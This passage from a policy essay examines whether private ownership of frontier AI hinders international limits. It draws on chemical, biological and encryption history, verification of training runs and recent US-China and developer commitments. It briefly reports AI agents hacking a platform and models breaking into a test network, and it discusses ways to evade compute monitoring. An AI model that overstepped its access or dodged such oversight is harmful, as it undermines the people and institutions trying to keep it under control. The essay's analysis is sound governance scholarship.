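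Companies also had a commercial reason to support ratification, because the treaty restricts chemical trade with countries that have not joined. In a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president warned that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States did not ratify.

Governments still had to pass their own laws to make the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules binding on companies. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that American firms might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out, since the Constitution protects them from unreasonable searches. It also thought a rogue company might make chemical weapons for a foreign power without its own government knowing. The United States ratified the treaty in 1997 and passed the law to implement it in 1998.

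### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the United States refused to support the draft, and the talks collapsed.

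Objections from American drug companies contributed to this. The companies accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating, but they opposed visits to sites that nobody suspected because they feared for their trade secrets. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made them warier. They also wanted "managed access", which lets the host limit what inspectors see. This weakened the proposed inspections and made it easier for officials to reject them as ineffective.

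In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), the US negotiator officially explained American opposition by saying that the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information. He denied that drug company lobbying had decided the matter. Officials would probably have denied this in any case, but they also had their own reasons to object, since the Defense Department and the CIA had secret biodefence research that inspectors might have exposed. Routine visits threatened both military and commercial secrets, so it is hard to say how much each concern contributed to the American opposition.

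American officials also argued that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous biological agents. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003) reports that Congress's auditors disagreed. They found that the final draft required countries to have such controls, and they found no procedure for overturning a refusal to export.

Yet the dispute over export controls was real. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, recounts in *The BWC Protocol* that Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted an expert panel that could overrule refusals to export. Ward's account does not really contradict the auditors. The chairman had largely left these demands out of the final draft, and Ward thinks this is why the draft could not win the consensus it needed.

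Ward also blames Russia and divisions within the US government. He suspects Russia of seeking definitions that would protect an illegal weapons programme. As a former American negotiator, he has an interest in spreading the blame, but the deal was already in trouble before the US rejected it. In May 2001, more than two months earlier, China, Iran, Pakistan and others called for a return to an earlier text full of unresolved disputes. The deal might still have succeeded, since governments had also fought over the chairman's draft of the chemical treaty shortly before they agreed on it.

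Biological weapons are harder to monitor than chemical weapons. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that chemical weapons must be produced in multi-ton quantities. According to Ward, a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and the equipment to make it might fit in one room. Drug companies' objections made a difficult negotiation harder, but it would probably have failed even without them.

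### Encryption

In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict the encryption that companies could sell abroad, and largely failed. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and intelligence agencies had long dominated the field, and US law classified strong encryption as a munition. When software companies began to sell encryption widely, the government generally let them export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys.

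Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In 1995, a French student took about eight days to break a 40-bit key of the kind used in the export version of the Netscape browser.

American companies complained that export controls on encryption were losing them sales, because foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere or download free ones. In 1993, the government offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but let federal agencies hold copies of the keys. Few customers wanted it. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

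Privacy campaigners added to the commercial pressure against the controls, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restrictions on publishing encryption code violated freedom of speech. The controls weakened despite international coordination. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but the United States relaxed its own controls about a year later.

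Encryption resembles frontier AI more closely than battleships do, because both are cheap to copy and most of their buyers are civilians. But strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread brought security benefits. That would be harder to say of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### How much can five cases prove?

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has been a success despite some violations, which shows that private ownership does not rule out arms control. But these cases cannot show that private ownership makes no difference, because no two of them differ only in ownership. The low military value of poison gas may explain the treaty better than the attitude of chemical companies does. Lamberth and Scharre also find that agreements are easier when fewer states have to join. The Washington treaty needed five governments, while the biological protocol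 needed a consensus in a convention with 143 members.

There is better evidence that industry's attitude depends on what it would lose from limits. The chemical industry is a useful test because it changed its position while remaining private. It opposed a ban when some of its members had recently made poison gas and supported one when they no longer did. Drug companies accepted investigations of suspected cheating, which would presumably have been rare, but fought routine visits. However, if losses include reputation as well as sales, this explanation can be made to fit almost any corporate position after the fact.

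The choice of cases may make these conclusions look stronger than they are. Governments at least tried to impose limits in all five, so the sample omits technologies that nobody tried to limit, perhaps because industry was too powerful. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) had to avoid the opposite bias in its dataset of 24 weapons technologies. It leaves out semiconductors and combustion engines partly because states had never seriously considered limiting them, so counting them as failures would have made the paper's theory look too strong. It also excludes cryptography, which supports armed forces but is not a weapon, so only four of these five cases would meet its criteria.

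A larger difference from frontier AI is that in the four weapons cases, private companies did not at once own the most dangerous form of the technology, pay for its development and depend on it for much of their income. Navies bought the battleships, governments held the nuclear bombs, and the chemical companies had left the weapons business before they backed a ban. Encryption is the closest parallel to frontier AI, and companies mostly won that dispute.

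Frontier models are general-purpose products, so a limit on them would probably cost a developer far more than the 1993 treaty cost chemical manufacturers. Developers may well accept reporting rules or inspections that protect their secrets, but these cases give little reason to expect them to support a cap on their main product unless it also binds their competitors.

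## Can limits on AI be checked inside private data centres?

Chemical companies accepted international inspectors in the early 1990s, while drug companies fought routine visits a few years later. Both industries were private, so ownership alone cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe look for the explanation in the technology.

In their theory, monitoring good enough to catch cheating can also expose a country's secrets. Two features of the technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

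Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version is developed separately, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could turn a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An agreement needs more inspection when the uses are harder to tell apart.

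Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors see beyond what they came to check. Inspectors in an enrichment plant learn about little except enrichment, but in a civilian drone factory they might learn how a commercial drone's power system works and which production lines the country could convert in a war.

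Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both features. This produced 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time.

| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, with the best prospects: long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology | 16 cases, with modest prospects if inspections are limited: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, with modest prospects if inspections are intrusive: nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | 5 cases, the "dead zone": cyber weapons, later drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 |

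Only one of the five dead-zone cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Outside the dead zone, states often avoided the dilemma. They could let inspectors into nuclear plants without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces. For eight technologies that were widely used but easy to recognise, including warships, they relied on their own intelligence instead of inspections.

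This fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than the 29 cases might suggest. The two boxes with the strongest predictions together contain only seven cases. Vaynman and Volpe also count the biological convention as support, arguing that its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. The theory is difficult to prove wrong if a signed treaty can be counted this way. Technologies that moved between boxes are better evidence, because the main rivals stayed the same.

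### Missiles and satellites

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space launch sites, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, space rockets looked different from missiles. They had become larger and took off from well-known centres, while missiles sat in hardened underground silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments limited long-range missiles in the SALT agreements. Better spy satellites are a rival explanation for this change, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to physical differences between the rockets. The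 physical differences and the better satellites probably both helped, as did the rough nuclear parity that the superpowers had reached by then.

By contrast, limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology developed. When governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, American officials thought they could spot a violation without inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

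Inspections might have helped, but by the 1980s armies depended on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and other businesses used them too. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about both military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Hostility between the superpowers cannot fully explain these failures. The two countries signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, and accepted intrusive missile inspections in 1987, the year the last round began. Private ownership does not explain the failures either. The Space Shuttle belonged to NASA, a government agency, yet it was one of the hardest things to verify.

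### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". This conclusion goes beyond their data, which cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them, because they class AI as an enabling technology. They did code some of the excluded technologies as a quick illustration, and found that semiconductors and high-performance computers are both widely used and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

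That would put AI's hardware in the dead zone. But states had little to gain from limiting computers, so the lack of agreements to do so shows little about whether such agreements could have been verified. If two governments came to think that an AI race threatened them both, they would have a reason to limit AI that they never had for limiting computers.

The answer also depends on what an agreement limits. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to judge what each system was for. Allied inspectors faced a similar task in Germany after the First World War. As victors, the Allies could demand access to factories, but their inspectors still had to work out which machinery was ordinary and which was for making weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

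A limit on the size of training runs avoids this problem, because it applies to a chatbot and a targeting system alike. Inspectors only have to measure how much computation took place. But the limit also restricts civilian work, which gives companies and governments more reason to reject it.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of chips in buildings with a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a secret site as detectable at about the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper does not look closely at active concealment.

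A rough calculation shows what that figure could mean for an agreement. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A site just too small to detect would then perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. It could break a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days but would need about 290 days to break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, so outside detection protects a high limit much better than a low one.

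Other researchers are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control has handled. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to start early with an incomplete inspection system, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

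According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), checks on data centres are workable, but detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. "Insurmountable" may therefore be right for limits on software inside drones, but it looks too strong for limits on large training runs.

### What ownership adds

Neither distinguishability nor integration depends directly on who owns a data centre. If a government nationalised one, the same chips could still serve soldiers, scientists and paying customers, and a foreign inspector could learn about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe did not score ownership, so their data cannot show whether ownership has a separate effect.

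Their reasoning does suggest an indirect effect. Technologies that begin as commercial products tend to be cheaper than those that begin in the military, because competition lowers costs, and cheap technologies spread. Private development has probably made AI more integrated than a secret state programme would have, and nationalising the developers now would not reverse that.

An owner can also make a technology easier to check. Missiles became recognisable partly because the superpowers put them in silos. A government could confine large training runs to separate sites with no customer data or intelligence work, so that inspectors would see less unrelated work. It could order a state laboratory to do this. Companies would probably have to be required by law, because they would lose the freedom to switch chips between training and serving customers.

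The clearest difference is that a company has its own secrets and interests. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces and somewhat less about their industries. A developer would probably rank its trade secrets first. A government might therefore accept an inspection that its companies would fight in court.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

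Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026. The channel needs no inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. They could still carry out such runs, but undeclared ones would be illegal.

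Developers, cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters would keep the records in a form that shows whether anyone has altered them. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive specified parts of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for a visit under "managed access" rules.

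Even modest records could reveal a lot. Data on how operators connect and use their chips might show how a developer organises training, which is one of its most valuable secrets. Records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A series of simple totals, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, could reveal when a developer was preparing a new model.

Daley argues that better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder. Suppose China worries about such leaks and will provide only weekly totals. American senators who dislike the agreement demand hourly records, pointing out that weekly totals could hide an illegal run. China becomes more worried, because hourly records would reveal more about its developers. Then someone invents a better way to analyse the data. It finds more hidden runs in the weekly totals, but it also extracts more secrets from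 them, including from totals China handed over years earlier. China may then decide to provide even less.

Negotiators faced a similar problem in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle the disagreement, because both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of a ban also emphasised that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

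Daley shows how this feedback loop could work, but not how strong it would be. Spy satellites probably helped the superpowers limit missiles, so better monitoring can also make agreement easier. The outcome depends on whether new tools help more with detecting cheating than with spying. Nobody seems to have measured this for data centres.

Daley wants the two countries to test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden, measuring what each system detects and what it leaks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also see verification research as a promising area for rivals to cooperate on. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing similar work for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles, and expects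 even good tests only to slow the loop down.

The agreement has two other weaknesses that better sensors would not fix. First, a country that expected its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival. Second, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI even under a strict cap on computation, so the threshold would gradually allow more capable AI. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year (an invented rate), then after three years a training run just below the threshold would achieve what once took about eight times the permitted computation. Reasoning models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computation when they answer questions.

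### Three ways to check

In November 2026, American, Chinese and British researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper that discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods of verification. They consider these methods complementary, but stress that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with governments and companies involved.

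**Oversight-based methods** depend on people with the right to look and ask questions, such as auditors, inspectors and regulators. This is the most mature approach, because inspectors have long done comparable work in nuclear and chemical plants. However, the United States and China have no agreement that lets them inspect each other's data centres. Oversight can also cover activities that leave little trace in computing records. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and others may prove undesirable.

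**Proof-based methods** let a developer show that a claim is true without revealing everything behind it. In one simple version, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors later choose some stretches of training at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats them and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both countries have verified, which might provide such a computer.

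Inspectors could check a run by repeating only a random sample of its stretches. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches and inspectors repeated 50, the chance of catching at least one falsified stretch would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. The method assumes that repeating an honestly recorded stretch gives the same result, and it cannot detect a run that the developer never recorded.

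More advanced cryptography might remove the need to repeat the work. The Chinese scholar Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but considers it unproven that such methods could protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. The basic mathematics is fairly mature, but methods for applying it to frontier training runs are not.

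**Infrastructure-based methods** collect evidence from the chips, cables and buildings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. It is meant to avoid the problem that China and the United States would each suspect the other's monitoring chips of spying. Further checks would be needed to show that the work behind the recorded data was permitted. Other researchers have proposed secure areas inside chips and tamper-proof enclosures around them.

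The infrastructure closest to use comes from export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these checks could be in place within about a year, and suggest that the same tools might later help monitor an international agreement. Detailed checks on training are further off, because engineers still have to build or stress-test much of the equipment.

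Governments could do some checking without help from companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellite images, from those that need its permission or special rules for hardware. The first group can help find a hidden data centre, but inspectors would need much more access to learn what a known one is doing.

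### What companies would have to do

States would sign an agreement like Daley's, but companies would carry out much of it. The table lists the companies' likely duties and the laws those duties would seem to require.

| Who | Likely duties | What national law would need to provide |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Declare large runs, keep records and answer questions about them | A precise definition of a large run, penalties for false records and protection for whistleblowers |
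| **Cloud providers** | Report large users and allow monitoring equipment | A duty to identify customers, and limits on confidentiality clauses |
| **Chip companies** | Account for their chips and build in any agreed monitoring features | Technical standards, and permission to share sales records |
| **All of them** | Allow managed access and stop an illegal run when ordered | Rights of entry for inspectors, protection of trade secrets and the power to issue an immediate stop order |

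Cloud records matter partly because a developer might split one run between several cloud providers. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five providers could each perform 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and stay below it, even though their total would be 50% above it. The law would therefore have to define when separate jobs count as one run, and let officials combine records from providers that would not normally share them.

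*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that China, the European Union and California already have binding rules on how companies use, test or disclose generative AI. Such rules make companies answerable to their own governments, but a rival government also needs evidence that the rules are enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and warns that legal and commercial obstacles may matter before technical ones. American companies could also challenge foreign inspections in court, as Congress's advisers feared chemical firms would.

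Delay would be a particular problem. Daley points out that discovering an illegal run no longer serves as a warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. If an illegal run took 100 days, inspectors noticed it after 40, and a court took another 70 to approve a visit, the developer would finish ten days before the inspectors arrived. A workable law would probably have to let officials suspend a run before hearing the company's objections, perhaps with compensation if the suspension proved unjustified.

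Developers also rent computing power abroad, so American and Chinese law would not be enough. Other countries that host large data centres would have to impose similar duties, or companies could move their undeclared runs there.

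## What have states and companies agreed so far?

Governments and companies have so far agreed to much less than declaring large training runs, which would require records, inspectors and new laws. None of the AI commitments between the United States and China is legally binding, and neither country can check that the other complies. Developers have made more detailed promises, but these are voluntary, and developers mostly judge their own compliance.

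| Commitment | Who made it | Legal force | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | The United States and China | Political statement | Nobody |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | Political agreement | Nobody, though each side would notice if the other stopped turning up |
| Humans are involved in major military actions (November 2026) | The United States and China, by the American account | Leaders' understanding | Nobody |
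| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Voluntary | Mostly the companies |
| Testing of new models | Developers and government institutes | Mostly voluntary | The institutes, for the abilities they test |

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so the new part was China's agreement. Neither government can check the other's compliance, because the relevant software sits inside nuclear command systems, which neither is likely to open to inspectors.

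Private control of AI did not affect this step, because the two governments own the weapons and the command systems and could make the promise without asking any developer to do anything.

Companies matter to any channel for reporting AI incidents, because a company will often be the first to know that its model has caused trouble. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

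The official US and Chinese accounts both include agreements to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, puts it in November.

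The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. The name itself hardly matters, but it is odd that the two governments do not report the same agreement about it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found a more serious mismatch after the May summit. Both governments claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

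The United States and China also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but also stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language dispatch *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement is limited at least partly because the American government wanted it to be.

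Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each government would tell the other. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

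玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that to set the rules, the US and China would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US and China discuss at November's AI talks?"), also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who thought his state could start cooperating with China before the federal government did.

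The US government would depend on developers for most of this. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by mistake. Beijing might notice before Washington did, and Washington could not honestly call it an accident until the company had checked its logs. Such an incident is plausible. Lim and Kok mention that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

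Lim and Kok also describe private-sector involvement as a key missing element of the proposed alert system. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, did expect Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple to attend the state dinner for Xi.

Even if companies reported better, the channel between the US and China might still fail. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because he thinks the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities to set up an alert system, and don't have to trust each other first.

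### What happened in November

The follow-up is unclear. In October, the US and Chinese governments were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue there would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

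Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the fact sheet in September.

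According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

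These are different rules. A drone that picked its own target in a small border clash would break the first but arguably not the other two. All three are also looser than the 2024 wording on nuclear weapons, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

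Bessent said the race for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. The US Commerce Department had tightened chip controls three days before the leaders met. Like the nuclear statement, the understanding places no demands on developers. Armed forces decide when to launch an operation, even if they plan it with a company's model.

### What companies have promised governments

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework setting its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

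Private control may have enabled this step. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, while China stayed out of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* (2024), which 27 other countries and the European Union adopted at the same summit. But companies could sign without following through. The safety frameworks they had promised were due by February 2025. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories was among them.

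Companies can also drop their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Its rivals had made no binding promise to stop if Anthropic did, so the commitments were hard to sustain.

Government testing comes closer to verification. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The models have since become much more capable and the tests much harder. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

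The test conditions favored the models because the network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and their safeguards were off. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking abilities. A government body had checked a company's statement about its product, which neither the United States nor China can do with the other's promises.

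The institute measured what the models could do, though, not whether OpenAI would honour its Seoul commitments. It presumably also needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models without safeguards. But if the US government had built the models in secret, it might have shown them to British intelligence but would hardly have let Britain publish the results.

If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, the institutes will have experience to offer. The Caixin article proposes also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. An American negotiator could promise much less on that subject than on nuclear command, because it is disputed how far the government can control releases.

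### Rivals who say they want to slow down

Some pressure for stronger agreements comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger", as Lim and Kok report, so he was not calling for a slowdown regardless of what China does.

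Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their labs, and the government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If a developer would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months (an invented figure), a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months. If Chinese developers did not wait, the American lead would shrink by about three months with each new model, and a 12-month lead would be gone after four. The wait is therefore much easier to defend if China accepts something similar.

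On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

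Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average would be the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity would be 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. A limit on perplexity would presumably be a minimum, and a developer whose model scored below it would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

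Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make a model much better at tasks like writing software without making it any better at predicting text.

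Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in which measure is adopted, but Kaplan's technical point looks right. Something similar happened after 1922, when governments that had capped their battleships competed in cruisers instead. Still, it is progress that two rivals are publicly arguing about how to measure a limit rather than whether to have one.

### Would it be legal, and is it a racket?

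OpenAI's proposal raises a more direct competition-law problem than Amodei's because it relies on rivals agreeing among themselves to hold back. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself threatened public safety.

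Companies may lobby together for a law that restricts them all, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability. Amodei's plan takes this route, and Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI. The government could also sponsor an agreement among developers, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements that the government organises for national defence.

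The need for antitrust clearance is the clearest case in which private control causes delay. If one government owned both laboratories, it could order them to observe a common limit without seeking antitrust advice. Private developers that say they want to slow down together must wait for permission from officials who may not want a slowdown.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable. If testing cost each developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic could easily afford it, but a company that had just reached the frontier might struggle. A government with the power to block training might also listen most closely to the companies it already knew.

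The waiting period is harder to explain as a trick to protect the leading companies, because it would affect those with the strongest models first. A rule also isn't necessarily bad because a company helped write it. Chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and those provisions still opened their plants to inspectors. Sacks's objection is a good reason to look closely at who would be exempt, who would pay and who would appoint the evaluators, but some limits could still be worth having.

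### Who hears about danger first?

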